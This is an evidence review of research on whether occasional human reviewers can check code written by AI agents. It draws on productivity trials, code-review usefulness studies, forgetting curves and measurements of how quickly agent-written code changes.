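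DX's finding that daily AI users reach their tenth pull request sooner suggests that AI also speeds up newcomers at work. But the new hires were not randomly assigned to use AI, so daily users may have been more confident or may have joined teams that divide work into smaller changes. The milestone also measures output rather than understanding, as do the tests in Qiao and colleagues' experiment.

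### Does AI help most where people know least?

An experiment in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) shows that AI can help people who are new to programming, but it doesn't show whether AI helps people who are new to a project. Developers with Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8 per cent faster than those without it, and less experienced programmers benefited more. People often cite this result to argue that AI should help newcomers more than experts because it can supply missing knowledge, but writing a small program from scratch requires no project context.

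*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR's first trial, studied 16 developers who knew their projects very well, having worked on them for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

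Part of the explanation was that the AI lacked the developers' tacit knowledge. One developer said that it acted like a new contributor and didn't pick the right place to make edits. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, but found this kind of knowledge very hard to give to the model. AI was more useful when the developers were working on something unfamiliar to them. It pointed one of them to a testing function in their own project that they hadn't known existed.

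Becker and colleagues therefore write that their results are consistent with a substantial speedup in unfamiliar codebases. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial did not test it, because all 16 developers were established members of their projects. The developers did lose more time on types of task they knew well, but the researchers describe such comparisons within their sample as speculative, and knowing a type of task is different from knowing a codebase.

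There are also reasons to expect newcomers to benefit less. AI can save them more searching, but they are less likely to notice its mistakes, such as deleting a line that older versions depend on. A trial that measures only time will capture the time saved on searching but miss any mistakes that surface after the task is finished. Newcomers could therefore save the most time with AI and also let through the most errors.

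A second experiment did not reproduce the 19 per cent slowdown (METR, 2026). It began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits needed 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

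METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

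Some of the new recruits' projects were smaller and less mature, so AI should have helped these developers more if the explanations for the 2025 slowdown are right. The estimates show less benefit, but they are too imprecise to settle the matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, so they could apparently tell to some extent where it would help.

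More recent figures rely on people's own estimates. In a METR survey from early 2026, reported by VibecodedThis in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. These estimates are also weak evidence, because participants in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Agents have improved a great deal since METR's second experiment, and AI probably saves established developers far more time now. But neither experiment included newcomers, so the idea that AI helps them most remains largely untested.

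### Finishing a task without learning from it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. The study came out of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. Its 52 participants, most of whom had at least four years of coding experience, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's main ideas.

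The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The researchers call the gap 17 per cent, but it is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

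The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. Code reviewers need both skills, but finding errors is closer to the purpose of a review.

Scores also varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

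| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
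| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The groups are also small, and the top score of 86 per cent comes from only two people.

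Other experiments show a similar split. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI while studying scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test. A smaller gain remained after a week. Excluding students who admitted breaking the test's rules reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and notes that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help made people worse at later tasks without it, mainly when they had asked for solutions rather than hints.

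People who delegate coding to AI may not remember the code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 per cent of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight after the session, compared with 48 per cent of those who used it. At a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. A student can forget a line and still understand the program, but the AI group also scored lower on the retention quiz as a whole.

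None of these experiments tested code reviewers, but a reviewer can still use an assistant in either of the two ways. They can ask it how the accounting program calculates totals and which other parts depend on the rounding rule, then check the answers against the code. Or they can ask it whether the change is safe and accept the answer, whether or not an agent's account of its own work is reliable. A reviewer who does that will probably know little more about the project at the next visit than at this one.

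## How much does a skilled outsider lose by not knowing the code?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a very small comparison between maintainers of one of METR's internal repositories and skilled contractors who had never seen the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to resolve the same issues. When both groups judged finished solutions, the contractors took only about twice as long.

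### Five small issues

METR took five recent issues from the repository and split one of them in two because it contained two pieces of work. Maintainers and outside contractors worked on them, and maintainers scored the solutions as if reviewing pull requests. A solution got 1 if the project could accept it unchanged, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

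| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a step that draws a chart crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8: a statistical procedure ignores weights | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | none reported | | |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min, on a slight variant | 14 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 min | none reported | | |
| 11: add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

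On the four tasks that have times for both groups, the maintainers took 35 minutes in total and the contractors took 356, about ten times as long. This understates the loss on issue 8, where the contractor's solution took nearly two hours and still needed changes.

The ratios may be a poor guide to longer tasks. The contractors lost 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes, which are similar amounts even though issue 8 took its maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed delay of about 80 minutes for getting started than a multiplier. An outsider would need a little over five hours for the 235-minute task with a fixed delay, but 39 hours with a tenfold multiplier. Four short tasks aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer, and METR reports no contractor time for the long one.

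Some of the lost time had little to do with the code. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts at its other tasks and found that, on the shortest ones, people spent 25 to 75 per cent of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Contractors working on the repository also lacked general knowledge that it required. They asked what DVC (a data management tool) was and needed reminding about bootstrapping (a statistical method). An outsider who knew both would have lost less time. Kwa and colleagues describe METR's expert contractors as probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, but that doesn't make them as good at statistics as the people who wrote this code.

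Issue 11 is the clearest case of missing project context. The task was to write simple comments, which is easy for any programmer who knows what the code does. The maintainer did it in five minutes, while the contractor took over an hour and a half, presumably because they first had to understand ten files.

The range of 5 to 18 comes from four comparisons in one repository, each based on a single contractor time. It is good evidence that the loss can be very large on small tasks, but we can't reliably estimate the usual loss from it.

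### Judging the same solutions

METR timed people scoring solutions produced by AI models. Contractors took 8 minutes on average and maintainers took 3.5, a ratio of about 2.3. Measured by time, an outsider loses far less when reviewing a change than when making one.

The contractors' verdicts were much less consistent. Different maintainers' scores had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for different contractors' scores. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that two people's scores have in common, about 80 per cent for maintainers and 30 per cent for contractors. Maintainers may still agree on a wrong score because they share a blind spot. But when two outsiders disagree about whether a project can accept a change, at least one of them is mistaken, and the project would normally ask only one. Comparing only review times therefore makes outsiders look better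 than they are.

This small comparison is unusually close to an occasional reviewer's situation, since the reviewers were skilled outsiders and AI agents had written much of the code. But the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) are weak by today's standards, and 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task had an average score of zero. People probably agree more easily about hopeless solutions than about nearly correct ones, so outsiders may well disagree more about the work of current agents.

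### One and a half million comments

The largest study of reviewers' familiarity with code comes from Microsoft. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) interviewed seven developers, who rated 145 comments that reviewers had made on their changes. The researchers then labelled another 844 comments by hand, trained a program to identify useful comments, and ran it on almost 1.5 million comments from five projects. The strongest sign of a useful comment was that the developer later changed code within one line of it.

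When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32 to 37 per cent of their comments were useful, depending on the project. For people who had reviewed the file before, the figure was 65 to 71 per cent. It rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at between 70 and 80 per cent. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports much the same pattern, with 33 per cent for reviewers new to a part of the codebase, about 67 per cent by their third review of it, and the project's average by their fourth. Both studies came from Microsoft and Greiler took part in both, so the second is hardly independent confirmation of the first.

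Having changed the file also helped in most projects, as did a year at the company:

| Project | Useful comments, file never changed → changed before | Useful comments, new at Microsoft → after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Bing | 60% → 71% | 62% → 67% |
| Visual Studio | 66% → 70% | 60% → 70% |
| Office | 67% → 72% | 60% → 68% |
| Exchange | 62% → 63% | no steady trend |

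Having changed a file once before helped as much as having changed it ten times. Changing a file appeared to matter less than reviewing it. Bosu and colleagues suspect this is because many teams have new developers review code before letting them change it, so someone who has changed a file once has usually reviewed it already.

New employees and those with a year's experience differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, while first and later reviews of a file differed by about 30. Reviewers from other teams did no worse than the author's teammates. These results suggest that a skilled outsider's main disadvantage is unfamiliarity with the code, not with the company. But authors probably ask people from other teams because those people know the code, so the comparison with teammates may overstate how well outsiders do.

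Learning may not explain all of the rise over the first five reviews. The share of useful comments can also rise because authors stop inviting weaker reviewers, just as newcomers' average output can rise because weaker newcomers drop out. New files may also exaggerate the gap, because even people who have been on the project for years are reviewing those files for the first time.

Even if it is all learning, someone who reviews the same file once a quarter takes a year to reach the fifth review, and the earlier reviews help only if they remember them. An agent's next change may well be in a different file, where the reviewer is a beginner again.

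### What counts as useful

The Microsoft measure puts outsiders at a disadvantage because they have more questions. The developers interviewed did not consider a question useful if the reviewer asked it only to understand the code, since answering it didn't improve anything. Suppose a first-time reviewer of the invoice change asks why the program used to round half a cent down. The question probably counts as not useful if the author explains and leaves the code alone, but it may be the most valuable comment in the review if nobody knows the answer and the author finds the tax office's rule while looking for it.

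A rough calculation suggests that questions probably explain part of the gap but not all of it. In a sample of comments from the open source project Nova, about 14 per cent were questions. Suppose that the share is the same for Microsoft reviewers who know the file, that 68 per cent of all their comments are useful, and that no question counts as useful. Then about 79 per cent of their other comments are useful. If first-time reviewers' other comments were equally good, 56 per cent of all their comments would have to be questions to bring their total down to 35 per cent, which seems too high.

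Another part may be false alarms. Bosu and colleagues suggest that first-time reviewers sometimes object to correct code because they make wrong assumptions about it. A human author who knows the project can dismiss such an objection. An agent that knows as little about the project as the reviewer may make the change and break working code.

A comment can also be useful without pointing to a defect. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, only about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect, and at least half concern long-term maintainability, such as how easy the code will be to change. A reviewer could therefore reach the 70 per cent plateau by suggesting clearer names, without finding a bug. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bird and Bacchelli, 2013) likewise found that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than people expected, although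 finding defects was still the main reason for reviewing. It also concluded that understanding the code and the change is the key part of reviewing.

The classifier was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. These errors would bias the comparison only if they were more common for one group than the other, and the researchers had no evidence either way.

### A project where familiarity made no difference

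Eight years later, Bosu tried again on an open source project and got a different result. In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) labelled 2,500 comments from Nova, the largest project in the OpenDev community, and found about 77 per cent useful. They also asked 160 OpenDev developers to rate examples of different kinds of comment, and used the average ratings to score the useful comments on a five-point scale. A comment about a missing input check scored 4.5, one about spacing or layout scored 2.7, and a comment that wasn't useful scored 0.

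This score had no significant link with how many times the reviewer had reviewed the file before (*p* = 0.63) or with the share of the file's code that the reviewer had written (*p* = 0.55).

The estimate was fairly precise, so the study was probably not just too small to detect an effect. A tenfold increase in earlier reviews was associated with a change of between −0.05 and +0.09 points. If the share of useful comments had risen from 35 to 68 per cent, as it did at Microsoft, the average score should have risen by more than a point. An effect that large would have been hard to miss unless the sample included very few first-time reviewers.

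The Nova analysis adjusted for how much code the reviewer had written across the whole project, which was clearly and positively linked to usefulness. People who have written a lot of a project's code tend to know more of its files, so the result may mean that knowing a particular file adds little for someone who already knows the project. The Microsoft figures include no such adjustment, and some first-time reviewers of a file were probably new to the whole project. Still, all the factors in the Nova model together explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation in scores, so project experience explained little of it.

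The treatment of questions can't explain why the studies disagree, because Turzo and Bosu labelled comments by almost the same rules as the Microsoft study. OpenDev developers in their survey rated questions sixth-highest of 16 kinds of comment, but a question still scored 0 if the code's author neither acted on it nor promised to.

A third study, of comments at an unnamed company, is closer to the Nova result. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (Rahman, Roy and Kula, 2018) examined 1,116 comments. Reviewers who had reviewed the file before wrote 87.2 per cent of the useful comments and 84.5 per cent of the others. This means that about 51 per cent of comments from people reviewing a file for the first time were useful, compared with 56 per cent from other reviewers, a gap of 5 points rather than 30. Reviewers who had seen the file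 more than once wrote 86 per cent of the useful comments and 79 per cent of the others, a larger difference. Questions were about equally common among useful and other comments.

The disagreement most likely arises because "first-time reviewer" describes different people in different places. At Microsoft, many first-time reviewers are new developers whose teams want them to learn the code by reviewing it. On OpenDev, contributors with the right access can add themselves to a review, so someone new to a file may pick a change they already understand. The subject of the comments may also matter, since a third of the Nova comments were about documentation, and an outsider can spot an unclear sentence without knowing how the program works.

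Occasional reviewers are more like the new Microsoft developers, because someone else decides which changes they see. The large gap at Microsoft is therefore more relevant to them than the lack of a gap at Nova, but that doesn't make the Microsoft figures more accurate. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) says the link between experience and review quality recurs in different settings, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong for experience with a particular file.

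### Defects that reviewers miss

For someone checking an agent's work, missed defects matter more than useful comments. They are also harder to study, because researchers have to wait for a defect to surface and then trace it back to the review that missed it.

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from the operating system Chromium OS. They found the first group by searching review comments for words such as "overflow" and "permission", and the second by tracing later security fixes back to the changes that had introduced the defects.

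Reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect. The odds ratio was 1.83, which, taken at face value, compares a person who took part in all of those reviews with a newcomer who took part in none. If the newcomer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a defect, the person who took part in all of them would have about a 65 per cent chance. This advantage is much smaller than the doubling in useful comments at Microsoft.

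General reviewing experience didn't make up for not knowing the file. People who had done more reviews across the project were slightly more likely to miss a security defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or rushed, or that finding security defects takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The Nova study found almost the reverse, with a benefit from project-wide coding experience but none from reviewing the same file. Both results could be right, since the studies measured different outcomes, but they are a poor basis for a general rule.

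How often reviewers caught a defect depended heavily on its type. They caught all 53 uses of known dangerous functions, which are visible in a single line, and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly. But they missed 62 of 65 cases of using a resource after releasing it, 72 of 81 failures to check input, and 58 of 66 problems with access control. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects visible in a few lines of code and miss those that require running the program or understanding more of the surrounding code.

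These proportions are not true detection rates, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and their search words may have favoured some types of defect. The contrast is still striking, and the reviewers were the project's usual ones rather than outsiders. If people who work on Chromium OS often miss defects that depend on distant code, a reviewer who learns the project well will probably miss many of them too. The researchers recommend automatic analysis and testing in addition to review for these defects.

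Changes that spread across the codebase are hard for everyone. On Chromium OS, each additional directory in a change lowered the odds of catching the defect by about a quarter. At Microsoft, according to Czerwonka and colleagues, the share of useful comments falls noticeably once a change covers 20 or more files. New hires there also gained breadth last, so outsiders probably lose most on wide changes, though neither study tested this directly.

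Reviewers miss defects in large changes partly because they don't know the code, but the order of the files also matters. In the experiment described in *First Come First Served* (2022), participants found a particular defect 34 times when its file came first in the review and only 18 times when it came last. Reviewers can compensate by starting with the most important file, but an outsider may not know which one that is.

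Two broader studies of bugs reach different conclusions about reviewers' experience. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) traced bug fixes at Mozilla back to the changes that had caused the bugs, and found that 54 per cent of reviewed changes had introduced at least one bug. Changes approved by more experienced reviewers were less likely to introduce bugs. However, the tracing method attributes each bug to whichever change last touched the repaired lines, and no reviewer could have foreseen some of these bugs.

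*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated an earlier study of the software toolkit Qt and applied its method to the browser Chrome. The review measures included reviewers' expertise, and their influence changed from one release to the next and depended on what else was in the model. Models without review measures predicted defects just as well or better. The number of earlier defects in a part of the code, its size and its authorship were much more reliable predictors. But the study added up the figures for whole directories, which would hide the effect of one unfamiliar reviewer on one change.

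### Is reviewing learned faster than changing code?

Learning to make acceptable comments on a particular file is probably quick. At Microsoft it took about five reviews, and the other two studies of comments found little or no gap. By contrast, new developers in the projects Zhou and Mockus studied needed months before they completed tasks at a normal rate. These results are not quite comparable, because five reviews of one file cover much less of the code than a normal workload across a project. None of these studies measured how quickly developers improve when they change the same file repeatedly, which would be a fairer comparison.

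METR's figures suggest that outsiders also start out less far behind when reviewing, taking about twice as long as a maintainer instead of ten times as long. But the figures cover only a first encounter with the code, so they don't show how fast either skill improves afterwards.

There is no good evidence that people learn to catch context-dependent defects any sooner than they learn to write code. Newcomers to reviewing may catch up first on useful comments, as newcomers to programming do on commits. Contractors at METR could reach a verdict in eight minutes but often disagreed with each other, and even established reviewers on Chromium OS missed most of the defects that depended on code elsewhere.

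The evidence suggests that occasional reviewers need to know more than the change and the task, but don't need full ramp-up. Contractors agreed with each other less than maintainers did. Microsoft's reviewers matched their colleagues within about five reviews, though only at making useful comments, which is an easy measure. A maintainer can reasonably expect a skilled outsider to make sensible comments on a file within a few reviews, but those comments are not a sign that the outsider would notice a wrong rounding rule.

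## How much project knowledge is lost between visits?

A reviewer who returns to a project after three months has forgotten some of what they knew about the code, and other people or agents have changed some of the code they still remember. What they gained from reviewing the same file several times lasts only if they have forgotten little and the code has changed little.

### A forgetting curve for code

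In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked 60 developers from ten GitHub projects how well they knew a file they had worked on. The developers chose the file themselves and answered without opening it. They rated their familiarity from 1 (barely knowing its purpose) to 9 (knowing its purpose, use and structure). The researchers treated these ratings as 10 to 90 per cent familiarity and compared them with each file's commit history.

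They wanted to know whether the ratings followed a forgetting curve that the psychologist Ebbinghaus described in the nineteenth century:

*R* = e^(−*t*/*s*)

Here *R* is the share of a file that a person still remembers, *t* is the number of days since they last edited it, and *s* is their memory strength, also in days. A larger *s* means slower forgetting. A person has forgotten half after about 0.7 × *s* days and remembers 37 per cent after *s* days.

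For the 27 developers who had committed to their file on only one day, the median memory strength was 65 days, so they would forget half of the file in about 45. For all 60 developers the median was 90 days. The researchers also asked people directly how long they took to forget half of a file. The median answer was 30 days, which gives a memory strength of 43. With these three values, the formula gives the following familiarity:

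| Time since last edit | *s* = 43 (developers' own estimate) | *s* = 65 (edited on one day) | *s* = 90 (all developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| A month (30 days) | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| A quarter (90 days) | 12% | 25% | 37% |

The curve with *s* = 65 fitted the ratings of developers who had edited their file on only one day fairly well, although some fit was inevitable because the researchers had calculated *s* from the same ratings. It did not fit the whole group, whose average familiarity rose again at around 100 days because several people who had been away that long had edited their file many times before. Familiarity had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the number of days on which someone had committed to the file. One developer who had committed on 11 days still gave a rating of 80 per cent after 299 days, when the curve predicts 1 per cent. Repeated editing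 may slow forgetting, but people who know a file well may also keep getting work on it.

Developers also knew a file better if they had written more of it (a correlation of 0.55). Keeping track of other people's changes to the file had almost no correlation with how well they knew it (0.04). That is discouraging for a reviewer who hopes to stay up to date by following a project's notifications, though some participants may have counted a glance at a notification as tracking. The study did not measure reviewing, so it gives no memory strength for someone who reads code without writing any, which could well be lower than 65 days.

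The figures are rough for other reasons too. Each developer gave only one rating, so the curve compares different people after different gaps and doesn't follow anyone over time. The formula also assumes that everyone knew the whole file on the day they last edited it. Someone who fixed one line may never have understood the rest, so the result can overstate forgetting. It could also understate it, because the researchers excluded people who badly misjudged the file's length or the date of their last edit, in case they had the wrong file in mind. This may have removed some of the people who had forgotten most.

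### What developers still know

In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig (2020) asked 17 developers to answer questions from memory about systems they had worked on. The researchers and developers then checked the answers against the code and its history. On average, 80 per cent of the answers were correct.

The developers scored at least 79 per cent on every question about architecture and also did well on questions about a given file's purpose. They did worse on individual methods, which are small units of code, scoring 55 to 75 per cent on questions such as what inputs a method needs. Fewer than half could say how large a file was or when it had last changed.

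This pattern suits a reviewer, who can look up a method's inputs in seconds but would take much longer to work out the architecture again. The study barely tested whether developers remember the reasons behind code. For the closest question, developers had to name a recently changed file and explain the change. They scored over 80 per cent, but they could pick a change they remembered.

Unlike the earlier study, this one found no significant link between the time since a developer had last edited a file and how much they got right about its code. The difference may be due to the systems studied, most of which had fewer than 10,000 lines. Many also had a single developer, who would know the program far better than a visitor who had reviewed a few changes to it.

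Krüger and Hebig also found no significant link between how well developers thought they knew their system and how well they answered questions about it. With 17 people, only a strong link would have shown up. Still, the forgetting curve is based entirely on such self-ratings, and a returning reviewer has little reason to trust a feeling that the code is familiar.

Some of the knowledge a reviewer gained outside the project may last longer. According to Krüger and Hebig, a 2009 study by Kang and Hahn indicated that developers forget methodological knowledge more readily than knowledge of the subject domain or technologies. A reviewer who uses the same programming language on other projects also keeps practising it between visits.

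### Getting back to work

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2009) examined about 10,000 recorded programming sessions by 85 people. They counted a new session whenever someone returned after at least 15 minutes without activity in their programming software. Programmers made their first edit in less than a minute in only 10 per cent of the sessions that included any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30 per cent.

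Much of that time may have had nothing to do with remembering. The delay is the same whether a programmer spends 40 minutes tracking down a new bug before changing anything or 40 minutes working out where they left off. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on how long resuming takes.

The simplest cue is the place where the programmer stopped. In 17 per cent of sessions, the first edit was in the same method as the last edit of the previous session, and about a third of those first edits came within a minute. Usually, though, programmers looked around first, typically visiting 2 to 12 places in the code. Some also checked a list of tasks (9 per cent of sessions), a list of errors and warnings (9 per cent) or the history of earlier changes (4 per cent). The recordings missed anything on paper, which may be a large omission. DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371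 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that they relied heavily on notes.

The times don't apply to a reviewer who has been away for weeks. Parnin and Rugaber did not separate short breaks from long ones, and most presumably lasted a few hours or a night. Their programmers were also often returning to their own unfinished work, while a reviewer returns to someone else's change and may never edit anything. The place where the reviewer last stopped is a poor cue if the new change is in another file.

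Notes should still help after a long gap, and so should looking around the code before deciding anything. A reviewer of the accounting program who writes down "rounds down because of a tax rule, ask the maintainer if this changes" doesn't have to rediscover the rule next quarter. In the survey *To Memorize or to Document*, 37 participants considered some kinds of knowledge more important to memorise than others but thought all kinds should be documented.

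There is very little direct evidence on people who return to a project after months away. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) proposed an experiment in which two groups would see the same code at different intervals. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) planned to test whether the quality of developers' code changes after a break, and its researchers knew of no earlier study that had done so. Both are research plans without results. The psychology experiment that *Breaks and Code Quality* cites to support an exponential forgetting curve lasted only 28 days, less than a third of the gap between quarterly visits.

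### How much of the code changes

Even a reviewer with a perfect memory would have outdated knowledge if the code changed between visits. If 30 per cent of the code they knew has changed, at most 70 per cent of their line-by-line knowledge still applies.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked about 649,000 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open source projects, following each line for at least five months, until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0 per cent of the agents' lines and 34.5 per cent of people's, with every pull request weighted equally. Around a tenth of lines changed within the first two weeks.

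Files were much more likely to change than individual lines. Later commits touched 84 per cent of the files that agents had worked on and 88 per cent of those that people had, typically about 10 days later. A reviewer who comes back after three months can therefore expect changes in most of the files they reviewed, even though most of the lines are still there.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found similar proportions in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed 24 per cent of the lines written by agents and 34 per cent of those written by humans. The agents' lines were newer on average, so they had had less time to change. The difference was not significant once the researchers compared code within the same project and allowed for file type.

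Researchers disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman's team ran 88 versions of the analysis on their own data. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, nearly always lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. The disagreement matters little to a returning reviewer, because in both of the larger studies a quarter to a third of the lines changed regardless of who wrote them.

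These rates apply to newly added lines, so they probably overstate how fast a whole codebase changes. But reviewers see these lines, so the rates are a reasonable guide to how fast a reviewer's knowledge goes out of date. Rahman and colleagues also found that lines change sooner in files that have changed a lot recently. Reviewers spend their time on such files, so the parts they know best may be among the first to change.

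A simple estimate combines forgetting and change. Suppose a reviewer remembers 25 per cent of a file after a quarter, as the curve with *s* = 65 predicts, and a fifth of the file has changed. If they are equally likely to remember the changed and unchanged parts, 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent of their original knowledge is both remembered and current, with forgetting causing most of the loss. If agents have replaced 90 per cent of the file, that figure falls to 2.5 per cent, and even a reviewer who had forgotten nothing would be left with 10 per cent.

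Counting changed lines only roughly measures how much knowledge is lost, because a one-line change can make the most important thing a reviewer remembers wrong. Suppose the tax office drops its rounding rule and the accounting program starts rounding half a cent up. A reviewer who remembers the old rule might reject a correct change, while one who had forgotten it would have more reason to ask how rounding should work.

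### Projects that agents keep rewriting

Agents wrote a small part of the code in most of these projects. The average project in Xia and Miller's sample had about 2,270 commits, and agents had helped to write about 170 of them, or 7 per cent. No comparable measurements exist for projects where agents write nearly everything, but individual accounts suggest that such projects can change much faster.

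In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, described 30 days of work in which Claude Code wrote every line. The work comprised 259 pull requests, which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. In a podcast interview transcribed on Versolexis, Cherny said that no part of Claude Code had been around six months earlier. This is a remark about his own product, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly true, a reviewer who returned after six months would recognise almost none of the code.

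Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, changed even more abruptly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents working in parallel rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, but some 1,600 errors then had to be fixed before the code would compile. Fortune (2026) reports that the whole job took six days, while Sumner, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), mentions 11. Fortune gives an estimate of a year for a human team.

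Although every line of the rewritten code changed within two weeks, Sumner was struck by how closely the new Rust code matched the old Zig code. A reviewer who knew the old version would probably still know the main components and how they fitted together. Developers in Krüger and Hebig's study also remembered this kind of knowledge best. The reviewer would have to relearn the details, and perhaps learn Rust. A returning reviewer would know less about a project that agents had rewritten by trying one design after another, because the architecture might have changed too.

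Finding out what happened in the meantime may also be harder. In Xia and Miller's projects, agents made nearly half of the changes to lines that agents had written. Perhaps no person ever knew why such a line changed, in which case a reviewer can find the reason only if the agent recorded it.

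## Which parts of ramp-up must an occasional reviewer repeat?

An occasional reviewer should need to set up a working environment only once. But on every visit they have to refresh their understanding of the whole project, learn any part of the code they haven't seen before, and work out what the new change is for. No study has followed such reviewers from one visit to the next, so this answer combines findings about newcomers, code reviewers and forgetting.

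### What lasts between visits

The table covers the eight parts of project context, along with general skill and the change itself. "Partly measured" means a study measured something close to the entry, usually in people who worked on the project full time.

| What the reviewer needs | When they learn it | Measured or inferred | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill, common technologies | Before they arrive | Inferred | IBM newcomers picked up technologies fairly easily; Google's engineers found them harder |
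| Subject domain | Mostly before they arrive | Inferred | IBM newcomers could usually work without full domain knowledge |
| Tools, access and environment | Once per project | Partly measured | IBM newcomers waited a week to two months; nobody has checked how long a setup keeps working |
| Conventions and work process | Once per project, plus any changes | Inferred | Newcomers learned the process by taking part |
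| Architecture | Partly again on each visit | Partly measured | Developers remembered it well, but they had worked on the system themselves |
| Who knows what | Partly again on each visit | Inferred | People change teams and roles |
| Low-level design and runtime behaviour | For each new area | Partly measured | First-time reviewers of a file did worse at Microsoft but not on Nova |
| Reasons behind the code | For each new area | Inferred | IBM newcomers looked for reasons when a task required them |
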